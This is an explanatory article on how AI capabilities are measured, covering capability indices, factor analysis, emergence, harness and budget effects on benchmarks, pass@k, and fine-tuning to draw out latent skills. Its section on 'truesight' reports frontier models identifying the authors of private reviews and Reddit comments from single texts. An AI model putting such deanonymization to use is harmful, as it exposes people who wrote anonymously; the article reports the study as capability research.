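This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. The probability is 27% when ability is one unit below difficulty, 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is one unit above, 88% at two units above and 95% at three. The analyst can't observe $\theta$ or $b$ directly, so looks for the values that best reproduce the scores.

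Suppose there are two tests and three models, and only model Z has a score on both. For simplicity, assume that each test is one question and that a model's score is its probability of success.

| Model | Test A | Test B | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 73% | not taken (27% expected) | 1 |
| Y | not taken (95% expected) | 73% | 3 |
| Z | 88% | 50% | 2 |

Z's two scores are two units apart on the logistic curve, so test B must be two units harder than test A. The scale has no natural zero, so we can set A's difficulty to 0. B's difficulty is then 2, and so is Z's ability, because Z gets half of B right. We can now calculate the abilities of X and Y from the one score each has, and from those abilities their expected scores on the tests they skipped. X and Y can be compared, even though they took different tests, because Z took both.

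The two expected scores are predictions about unmeasured performance, and they could be wrong. If Y took test A and got 60% instead of 95%, the tests might not depend on a single ability. Y might also have refused some questions, or the harness might have parsed its answers incorrectly.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI does this with real benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have 6,802 cells, so about four in five were empty. Their formula adds a slope $\alpha_b$ for each benchmark:

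$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $C_m$ the capability of model $m$ and $D_b$ the difficulty of benchmark $b$. The slope determines how fast scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes (0.08 and 0.21). A model with 140 points should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with 150 points should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

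A score near 0% or 100% gives little information about a model's ability, because the test was much too hard or much too easy for it. Epoch AI therefore includes a model in its index only if at least four of the model's scores fall between 10% and 90%. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot really capture a model's capabilities. They chose one for simplicity and checked how much it missed. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single number accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on average, and on those with more than 25 it accounted for 71%. This is a good fit, but most of these scores were also used to estimate the models' capabilities, and fitting such scores is easier than predicting new ones.

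Some of the prediction errors followed a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its index value implied on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google DeepMind optimise their models for different things.

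Misses of this kind matter in the search for latent capabilities because a score far below the prediction could mean that the test conditions kept an ability from showing. It could equally mean that the developer never trained the model for that kind of task. Researchers can't tell which from the index alone, but they can use it to choose where to test more carefully.

### General capability and "Claudiness"

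A one-number formula assumes a single dimension. Principal component analysis lets an analyst estimate how many dimensions are needed to describe the scores. Suppose four models score 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% on one benchmark, and 25%, 35%, 65% and 75% on another. Plotted on a graph, these scores lie close to a sloping line. A model's position along that line, a weighted sum of its two scores, is the first principal component. It accounts for about 99% of the variance, or spread, in the data. The second component runs at right angles to the first and accounts for the rest. With dozens of benchmarks the procedure is the same, and each new component accounts for as much of the remaining variance as possible.

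Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this to the data behind the index, which then combined 39 benchmarks. The analysis kept benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. It filled in missing scores with estimates from similar models, which may have made the scores look somewhat more alike than they are. The first component captured about half the variance. All its listed weights were positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, to 0.19 for the most difficult tier of FrontierMath. A model that ranks high on this component therefore does well on nearly every benchmark in the collection.

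To see which components were more than noise, Epoch AI compared them with components from random data of the same shape. Only the first was clearly more than noise, and the second was borderline. The second component gave positive weights to benchmarks in which a model acts as an agent, for example by operating a computer, and negative weights to some tests of vision and advanced mathematics. This mixture had no obvious name, but the five models that ranked highest on it were all versions of Claude, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness".

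The nickname "Claudiness" is a placeholder and slightly arbitrary. The five lowest-ranking models all came from OpenAI, and principal component analysis doesn't determine which end of a component is positive, so with the signs reversed the same result could have been named after OpenAI. It would be a mistake to treat Claudiness as a property that Anthropic's models contain, because the component describes a contrast between the models in one dataset, and newer models could change it.

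Epoch AI offers two explanations for the much larger first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to improve each one individually. Scores still rise together because customers want all of these abilities and developers work on each of them.

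A strong correlation between benchmark scores doesn't by itself show that the abilities they measure are related. Suppose a developer with a growing budget has separate teams for coding and geography, and neither team's work helps the other. Its models in three successive years score 20%, 50% and 80% on coding, and 25%, 45% and 85% on geography. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.98, although the growing budget is all that connects them. Comparing only models from the same year would remove some of this effect, but would leave fewer models to compare.

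How well a high index value predicts unmeasured capabilities depends on which of the two worlds we are in. In the deep world, it is a good reason to expect strong performance on tasks nobody has tried, but in the contingent world it provides little evidence about abilities that no developer has worked on.

Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. It also mentions that developers are spending heavily on specialised training data, which would be odd if improving one capability improved all the others. But this specialised training might still improve many other capabilities.

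Epoch AI proposes testing the two explanations with a benchmark that measures something unusual and whose questions have not leaked into training data. Scores that followed the general component would support the deep world explanation. But people outside the companies don't know what the training data contains, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks also attract more attention when the best models do badly on them, so a collection of well-known unusual tests would probably make the contingent world look more likely than it is.

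### Three factors, or model size

Psychologists usually prefer factor analysis to principal component analysis. It also looks for a few dimensions behind many scores, but it allows each test some error of its own, such as confusing instructions. The basic equation is

$$x = Lf + e,$$

where $x$ is a model's list of test scores, $f$ its levels on the underlying factors and $e$ the errors. $L$ contains the loadings, which state how strongly each score depends on each factor.

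An early study of this kind, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), analysed 29 models from 2020 to early 2023 on 27 tasks. It found three factors that accounted for 82% of the variance, which the team named comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling.

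The statistical model fit the data poorly, as the team expected with so few language models. A second statistical method, better suited to small samples, gave broadly the same three groups of tasks. But the reasoning factor depends heavily on two closely related language models, text-davinci-002 and its successor text-davinci-003, which scored 3.11 and 3.58 on it. None of the other 27 scored above 1.04. The factor may therefore partly reflect whatever OpenAI did differently with those two.

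The loadings can also show that a test measures something other than its label suggests. BBQ, a test for social bias, loaded on the reasoning factor as strongly as the mathematics benchmark GSM8K did. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checks such labels on a larger scale, across 56 benchmarks. It pairs benchmarks that are supposed to measure the same concept and tests whether a trait estimated from both predicts models' answers to individual questions better than a trait estimated from only one. It also cites a 2024 finding that model rankings on many safety benchmarks closely follow general capability. A better score on such a benchmark may therefore be weak evidence of greater safety.

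Language models differ from people in having a published size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, argues that factor analyses mistake this size for an ability. One of its targets is a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac, who found a single factor behind 65.6% of the variance in benchmark results and called it "Artificial General Ability". Kearns proposes a "structured capabilities model", in which size affects several capabilities and these in turn affect the scores:

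$$B' = L[w \log n] + E$$

$n$ contains the models' sizes, measured by number of weights, and $w$ is how much size contributes to each capability. $L$ contains the loadings, as before, and $E$ contains the errors. $B'$ contains the scores, corrected for guessing and transformed to undo the S-shape of the logistic curve.

Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 openly available models from a public leaderboard on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a multiple-choice benchmark. A conventional linear factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance the subtasks shared. In the structured model, three factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first loaded mainly on simple counting and parsing, the second on reasoning steps and things like sarcasm, and the third on keeping track of changes over several steps. The third appeared mostly in the largest models.

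Size explains part of what the scores have in common, but the results do not support Kearns's stronger conclusion that the general factor is an illusion produced by size. Removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between subtasks only from 0.64 to 0.48. The dominant factor broke up because the scores were converted, since a version of the analysis with the converted scores but without size gave almost the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%.

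### Apparent jumps and predictions from smaller models

Researchers could not predict a large model's abilities from smaller models if those abilities appeared without warning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) reported many such cases, and called an ability emergent if it was absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. On a modular arithmetic task, for example, small models showed no ability, and accuracy began to rise only once training used more than about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations.

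Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of metric could create such a jump. Suppose a problem has a five-digit answer, which is marked correct only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its score is $p^5$.

| Digits correct | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
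| 90% | 59% |

The left column rises in equal steps, while the right column seems almost flat at first and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates this pattern. A model that solves one problem in a thousand will score zero on a 100-problem test about nine times in ten.

This explains much of the mystery, though a jump in fully correct answers can still matter in practice. A password that is 80% correct, for example, doesn't work. Recording partial success as well is useful to testers because it may rise long before the headline score does. Researchers have also tried fine-tuning smaller models to predict abilities that larger models will show without fine-tuning.

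Later work mostly predicts scores with smooth curves. In 2024, Owen fitted a logistic curve for each benchmark, relating scores to the computing power used in training. The same year, Ruan and colleagues replaced computing power with models' scores on other tests. They reduced 77 models' scores on seven benchmarks to three principal components, then fitted curves to predict scores on harder tasks from these components. Curves fitted only to the weaker models predicted the stronger models' scores better than size or computing power did, including on some of the supposedly emergent tasks.

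Kearns repeated this kind of test with the structured model. For each of the 19 subtasks, he estimated the AI models' capabilities from their scores on the other 18. He then used the lowest 80% of scores on the held-out subtask to estimate how scores depended on those capabilities, and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 3.561 when he predicted from model size alone, 1.473 with Ruan's method and 1.156 with the structured model. These errors are on the converted scale, not in percentage points.

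The structured model's lead over Ruan's method was not statistically significant ($p = 0.637$). It won on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but a method with no real advantage would win at least that many about 18% of the time, and a single subtask produced about 70% of the difference in the averages. The better supported result is that other test scores predict performance much better than model size does. However, the held-out subtasks were not completely unseen. The method needed most models' scores on them to predict the rest, so in this form it could not be used for a task that no model has attempted.

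All three methods also did worse on the top fifth of scores than on the scores used for fitting. This is a problem when applying them to frontier models, whose scores are always at the top of the range.

### Whether the units are equal

According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the index's scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) disputes this in *General capability*, arguing that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units as the Celsius scale does. The index can therefore show that one model is better than another, but not by how much.

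The index has equal units in one sense. Under the logistic formula, ten extra points multiply a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor wherever the model starts. With the slopes given above, that factor is about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI. But this follows from the choice of curve, and another S-shaped curve might fit the scores equally well while putting different distances between the models. The formula also assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from its position and steepness. Lewis points out that without this assumption, the index would give only the order of the models.

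Even if the units were right for success on benchmark questions, they might not be right for the ability people care about. Ho and colleagues found that the index is closely related to the time horizon, a measure of how long a task takes human experts when a model can complete it half the time. On their original scale, with $C$ for capability, the relation is

$$\text{time horizon} = e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}.$$

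GPT-4, at 1.60 on the index, works out to a horizon of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5, at 2.65, to about 3 hours. A model exactly halfway between them on the index would have a horizon of about 26 minutes. The two halves of the gap are equal in index points, but in minutes the second is about seven times as large as the first. Epoch AI accepts in its FAQ that other things people care about need not be linear in index points. Someone still has to decide which scale measures capability itself, because that can't be determined from the scores.

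This affects claims about the speed of progress. Both the index and time horizons seemed to rise faster from 2024. Lewis suggests that part of this apparent acceleration may come from the tests, because many new benchmarks of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared just as developers released models trained for those tasks. The slopes of newer benchmarks in the index are also about 1.5 times the earlier average. He calls the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive, and a real acceleration remains possible.

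The order of the models is much less fragile. Lewis finds that index values correlate at about 0.97 with simple ranks. The order is enough for many decisions about testing. If a new model ranks above every model that has been tested for some dangerous skill, the old negative results are no longer reassuring, whatever the size of the gap.

### Abilities outside the test set

No analysis of scores can reveal an ability that none of the tests draws on. In the equation $x = Lf + e$, such an ability has a loading of zero on every test, so changing its level in $f$ would not change the predicted scores. Burnell and colleagues say that their 27 tasks may have missed creative abilities, such as writing poetry or novels. Testing more models on the same tasks would not have revealed any ability those tasks missed.

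One could argue that a model with a high general score probably has an untested ability too. This argument assumes something like Epoch AI's deep world. Data can support the argument if other models have been tested for the ability and their results correlate with their general scores. No such data exists for an ability that nobody has tested in any model.

Patterns in scores can also fail to reveal an ability that the tests do cover. If every model is tested under the same handicap, no model stands out. For example, a table of arithmetic scores from many large models around 2021, all answering directly, would have ranked the models and perhaps predicted the next one's score quite well. But it would not have indicated the large gains that models made in the 2022 experiments by writing out their steps.

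## Experiments that change the test and leave the model unchanged

The 2022 experiments changed only the prompt. Testers can also swap the harness, allow more attempts or raise the budget, and see whether the score changes. If it rises, the old set-up may have hidden an ability, the new one may be doing part of the task for the model, or the model may have succeeded by chance because it had more attempts.

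### One set of games, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting, and the score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored 7.8%, although it had finished the much longer game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this to the harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of moves with brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest messages.

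OpenAI reran the public games, this time retaining the model's reasoning and using compaction, which summarises long histories instead of cutting them off. Sol's score on those games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, later tested OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on games that are not public:

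| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The commonly quoted figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. The gap between the harnesses is 35.9 points when both use maximum effort and 80.5 points when both use low effort. Oddly, Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort than with a little. Perhaps this is because the harness discards private reasoning, so a model that does none loses nothing, but that is a guess.

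People disagree about which figure describes the model. ARC Prize now reports both. It uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under equal conditions, and the adapter to show how well a model does with the memory features its own developer built for it. It still thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to manage with the Standard harness. OpenAI wants evaluators to use the settings it deploys in its products, because it trains its models with their earlier reasoning available. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the result to the harness, noting that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

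That headline goes too far. According to ARC Prize, the adapter keeps and condenses what the model has already produced and supplies no rules or solutions. Sol reached only 38.3% with similar help, though on a different set of games, so the settings don't solve the games by themselves. By Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model can do something if it succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions, so Astra can play these games. The 62.7% is a narrower measure of how well Astra plays when it has to decide for itself what to write down. Outsiders have to take some of this on trust, because ARC Prize cannot read the reasoning that the adapter passes along.

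The Next Web is right that many reports, including its own, made a different mistake by comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores come from different harnesses. Switching from Sol to Astra in the Standard harness raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%, and this is the gain to credit to the new model.

Tools make it harder to attribute a score to the model alone. In another harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could run its own code, and for a maze game with guards it wrote one program to find routes and another to handle combat. ARC Prize counts this as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human players had no code interpreter. Astra wrote these programs itself, but if a harness came with a finished maze solver, success on the mazes would be due to the solver. To check whether a harness is responsible for a high score, testers can put a much weaker model in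 it and see whether the score stays high.

### Erdős problems on a budget

Limits on money and time are also test conditions. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested models on 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were open in August 2026. Models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. They had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of Astra solved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

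Even a fixed budget can be enforced incorrectly. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so the harness used Sol's, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Attempts that stopped at the limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and removed a third solution because it had cost $405. They couldn't correct for the inaccurate balance shown to Astra during the attempts, which may have affected how it paced its work.

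They also made further, less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and changes to the harness. Counting every attempt, Astra solved five of the 68.

| Problem | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

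Of the 63 remaining conjectures, 56 had two to five completed attempts each, and all 172 of those attempts failed. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run.

Guessing can't produce a proof that Lean accepts, so all five solutions are real. Astra solved the two problems from the benchmark run every time, so those results weren't luck. It seems to have solved the other three more because of bigger budgets than repeated attempts, since every solution to them cost more than $300. The score of two is still the right one for comparing Astra with the other four models, which didn't get the extra attempts, but the score of five is better evidence of what Astra can sometimes do.

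By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. The total includes everyone's solutions, whatever they cost and whether or not AI was involved, so it is not any model's score. The published proofs may also end up in the training data of later models. To deal with this, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) proposes comparing models only on problems that were still open when their training data ended.

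Company announcements are harder to interpret than either count because they tend to leave out failures. When OpenAI announced ten mathematical results in August, its researcher Noam Brown acknowledged unsuccessful attempts on other major problems. But eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that the company didn't disclose how many attempts failed, so readers can't calculate the success rate.

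### Counting attempts with pass@k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Testers don't know $p$, and if they substitute the observed success rate, the formula's result is too low on average. Suppose $p$ is one half and $k$ is 2, so the true value is 75%. A tester who makes two attempts will see no successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time and two a quarter of the time. The formula gives 0%, 75% and 100% in these cases, a weighted average of 62.5%.

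The unbiased estimator gets round this by counting. The tester makes $n$ attempts, at least as many as $k$, of which $c$ succeed. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain at least one success:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

In the example, this gives 0%, 100% and 100%, which average to the correct 75% when weighted by their probabilities. The method works because any group of $k$ attempts is as good a sample as any other. Now suppose two of ten attempts succeed and we want pass@5. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts out of ten, and 56 of them contain no success, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. On a benchmark, testers calculate this for each question and average the results.

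An unbiased estimate of pass@k can still be a bad measure of ability. Take a multiple-choice test with four options and a model that picks at random. It has a 25% chance of being right on one try, but over ten tries the chance of at least one right answer is

$$1 - 0.75^{10} \approx 0.94.$$

A model that guesses at random on four-option multiple-choice questions would score about 94% at pass@10, which counts a question as solved if any of ten answers is correct. If the answer were a five-digit number, ten random guesses would include it about once in ten thousand times, and a score of 94% would be impressive. Testers should therefore compare pass@k with the score expected from guessing. They can also grade only the most common of the ten answers, which would give a guesser a score of about 25%.

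Someone or something also has to pick out the successful attempt. Lean can do this for proofs, and a programmer can run tests on ten versions of a program and keep one that passes. But someone with ten different answers to a medical question doesn't know which to believe, because they don't have the benchmark's answer key.

There is still a good argument for looking at the best attempt. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that average performance is a poor early warning of what AI agents could do with enough resources to get round incidental failures. It allows people to step in when an agent runs into a CAPTCHA or broken infrastructure. This seems right for tasks like hacking, where an attacker can see whether a break-in worked and needs only one success.

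### The Capability Frontier

*The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) takes the best-attempt approach close to its limit. According to its subtitle, benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. The team ran each of 21 models ten times on the questions in 16 benchmarks. The best single model on each benchmark scored 82.4% on average. An ideal router, which sends each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly, would have scored 88.8%. With a perfect judge to pick out the right answer from the 210 attempts at each question, the score would have been 95.2%.

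The 82% in the subtitle is a reduction in errors. Accuracy rose by 12.8 percentage points. The size of the error reduction depends on the averaging method. Errors over all the benchmarks fell from 17.6% to 4.8%, a reduction of 73%. The paper gets 82% by averaging the reductions for each benchmark, so a rise in accuracy from 97.4% to 100% on one easy coding test counts as a 100% reduction.

The paper states that its judge never makes a mistake and costs nothing. Its conclusion describes the comparison as matched in cost, but that can't be true of the 82% figure, because by the paper's own numbers, getting ten answers from every model cost about 55 times as much as using the best model once, before paying for any judge.

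The effect of the perfect judge varies a lot between benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each, the score rose from 94% to 100%. Twenty-one models that knew no science would also have scored 100%, because 210 random guesses are practically certain to include the right option. On BigCodeBench, the score rose from 35.8% to 77.5%. Most of that gain is probably real, because working programs are much harder to produce by chance, but a user would need tests as good as the benchmark's own to benefit from it.

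Fowler and colleagues are more careful about a different kind of luck. Suppose 21 models each have a 50% chance of answering a question, and each tries ten times. The luckiest will get about eight right on average, and a naive router would report that as its true success rate. The expected excess is roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln L}{G}},$$

where $L$ is the number of models, $G$ the number of attempts by each and $\sigma$ the spread of single results. More models make the problem worse and more attempts make it better. The team corrected for this, which lowered the router's score on BigCodeBench from 53.6% to 49.1%.

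After the correction, the ideal router still cut errors by 54%, which is decent evidence that different models get different questions right. But no existing router can always predict which model will answer correctly. These figures all describe 21 models combined, so they don't show that any one model has a large unmeasured ability. Testing for that would require measuring pass@k for each model separately, with a practical way of choosing among its answers.

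### From "truesight" to a measured ability

Early users of GPT-4's base model, the version that OpenAI hadn't yet trained to chat, reported that it sometimes identified them from their writing. *Language Models Model Us* recounts the best-known case, in which the model identified Gwern with 92% confidence from a 300-word comment. Users called the ability "truesight". Some of them argued that the usual evaluations would miss it, because chat training makes models less likely to offer bold guesses and evaluators set narrow tasks. They said truesight tended to appear when a base model was freely continuing someone's text.

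The Gwern case was easy because he had posted more than 11,000 comments on the same forum. It also only weakly supported the claim about chat models. One user gave the comment to the public, chat-tuned GPT-4 and got Gwern's name ten times out of ten. Another user got it from the chat version only on the third wording of the prompt. So chat training hadn't removed the ability in this instance, though the wording of the prompt seemed to matter.

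Controlled tests started with easier tasks. *Can Large Language Models Identify Authorship?* (2024) had models choose the author of a text from a list of candidates. GPT-4 Turbo did better than older BERT-based models and a simple word-frequency method. *AIDBench* (2024) gave models a target text and two others, and asked which of the two was by the same author. For *Guardian* articles, the same-author text was on a different topic from the target, so a model couldn't succeed by matching topics. GPT-4 Turbo could still make reasonable comparisons.

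*Language Models Model Us* tested personal traits instead of names. It gave GPT-3.5-turbo, a chat model, excerpts of about 300 words from old dating profiles. The model got gender right 86% of the time, compared with 50% for a baseline that used only how common each answer was. It also beat the baseline on education (79% to 56%) and ethnicity (82% to 60%). On sexual orientation it scored 67%, well below the baseline's 93%, which was high because nearly everyone in the sample was straight. Removing profiles with words that revealed the author's gender lowered accuracy on gender only from 90% to 88%.

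The closest test of the original claim came in November 2026, in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, without web access, tools or a list of candidates. The largest set was 15,136 anonymous reviews that 3,342 people wrote for a machine-learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the names had been public, and one of the researchers had access as a former co-chair. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55.4% of the reviews, or 50.1% if the name had to match exactly. The figure was 48.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, 37.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 22.3% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 5.4% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Picking a name at random from the full list of reviewers, which the models didn't have, would succeed about 0.03% of the time.

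Memorising the reviews can't explain this, because they were private. Knowing which researchers work on which topics could explain part of it, so Desai and colleagues ran a topic baseline on 34 recent papers about language processing. They gave Opus 5.5 either five keywords or the title and abstract, and asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem, without asking who wrote the paper. Its answers included one of the paper's authors in 12% of cases with the keywords and 53% with the title and abstract. When the model read the full text and had to name an author, it succeeded in 76% of cases. The difference between 53% and 76% is only eight papers. Much of what looks like recognising someone's writing is evidently knowledge of their field.

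Style does seem to matter, though. The team had Argon rewrite texts to disguise the author's style while keeping the meaning. On another set of private reviews, accuracy for Opus 5.5 and Argon fell from about 41% to about 15%.

Repeated runs make luck an unlikely explanation. On Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 named the right account about 31% of the time. If every comment had a 31% chance of being matched correctly in each run, the model would have got 0.3% of them right in all five runs. It got 25% right every time and 63.2% wrong every time, so its pass@5 (the share it got right at least once in five runs) was 36.8%, only about six points above its score on a single run. The model's stated confidence also gives some indication of which answers to trust. On the recent public texts, it was right 87% of the time when it stated a confidence of 25% or more, so someone trying to unmask an author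 doesn't need a perfect way to check its answers.

The harness could make the model seem better or worse at identifying a text's author than it was. In an early run through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the model quoted the account holder's email address when identifying a text the account holder had written. Any success of that kind is due to the harness. Claude Code also led to more unanswered questions. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when run through Claude Code, compared with 14 when the team queried it directly. The team used direct queries for nearly all its results.

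More computation helped mainly with accounts that were slightly familiar to the model. The team had each model rate its familiarity with an account from the username alone. Between low and maximum reasoning effort, Fable 5.2's accuracy rose from 8% to 38% on accounts it rated a little familiar, though there were only 19 of these. It stayed near 89% on very familiar accounts and rose from zero to 8% on unfamiliar ones. This fits the explanation that Desai and colleagues favour, that models recognise people whose writing appeared often in their training data. Fable 5.2 identified 69% of comments by users with over 500 posts in the relevant forum during the past year, and 2% of comments by users with none. This explanation makes "truesight" a more modest claim and predicts that the ability will fail on people whose writing was rare in the training data.

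The users were right that the ability existed but wrong that tests of chat-tuned models would miss it, at least when the models are current and the tester asks directly. Chat training may still hide part of the ability. The study can't measure this because none of the five models that named human authors was a base model. Measuring it would require giving the same texts to the base and chat versions of one model.

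## Fine-tuning experiments that separate drawing out a skill from teaching it

Fine-tuning of any kind, including chat training, can leave testers unsure whether it drew out a skill or taught it. Suppose a model gets 30% of a set of chemistry questions right, and 80% after a tester fine-tunes it on a thousand examples. The tester can't tell from these scores whether the model already knew the chemistry or learned it from the examples. The difference matters because anyone with the weights and a few examples may be able to draw out a latent skill, whereas teaching a missing one may take data that is hard to get.

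Harding and Sharadin suggested that success after very little fine-tuning is evidence that the model already had the ability, but they did not specify how little. Researchers have since tried to measure the amount of fine-tuning by how many weights have to change, how many examples the model needs, or how much information it takes from them.

### Training a hundred weights

The physicist Elizabeth Donoway and colleagues counted weights in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a paper for the 2025 NeurIPS conference. They chose some of a model's weights at random, trained only those and left the rest as they were. They then compared the result with full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. If $S_0$ is the score before fine-tuning, $S_N$ the score after training $N$ weights and $S_{\text{full}}$ the score after full fine-tuning, the recovered share of the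 gap is

$$R(N) = \frac{S_N - S_0}{S_{\text{full}} - S_0}.$$

In the chemistry example, a score of 55% would recover half the gap. Training 10 to 100 of the models' billions of weights recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

A logistic curve fits the relation between the number of trained weights and the recovered share. One way to write such a curve is

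$$R(N) = \frac{1}{1 + (N_{50}/N)^s},$$

where $N_{50}$ is the number of weights that recovers half the gap and $s$ sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose 100 weights recover 50% and 10,000 recover 95%. Then $s$ is about 0.64, and the curve predicts 19% for 10 weights and 81% for 1,000. The first 100 weights achieve slightly more than the next 9,900.

A hundred 32-bit weights have room for 3,200 bits, or about 400 characters of text, which is too little for a chemistry course. Most of what the model needed to answer the questions must therefore have been in the other weights. The numbers of weights reported are also upper bounds, because a better choice of weights might do the same with fewer.

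Part of the gap may have little to do with the skill, though. If half the gap comes from answers in the wrong format, training a few weights could correct the format and close that half. Closing the last few per cent takes far more weights, and that could be where the model learns something new.

### Excess description length

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) measures the information directly, starting from the model's loss on an example. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of $p$, the loss is $-\log_2 p$ bits. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, one eighth gives 3 bits, and 71% gives about 0.5 bits.

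The loss is also the length of a message. Imagine that Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model. Alice has a set of questions with their answers, and Bob has only the questions. Alice sends the first answer in a code that gives short messages to answers the model considers likely, so the message takes as many bits as the model's loss. Both then train their copies on that answer in exactly the same way, and Alice sends the second answer using the updated model. After the last answer Bob has everything he needs to reproduce Alice's fine-tuned model. If $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ just before the model learns from it, Alice has sent

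$$\text{MDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i$$

bits. MDL stands for minimum description length.

Some of those bits did not make the model any better at new questions. Even the finished model has some average loss on examples it hasn't seen, $L_{\text{test}}$, and would need that many bits for each new answer. Subtracting this amount for all $n$ examples leaves the excess description length, or EDL:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

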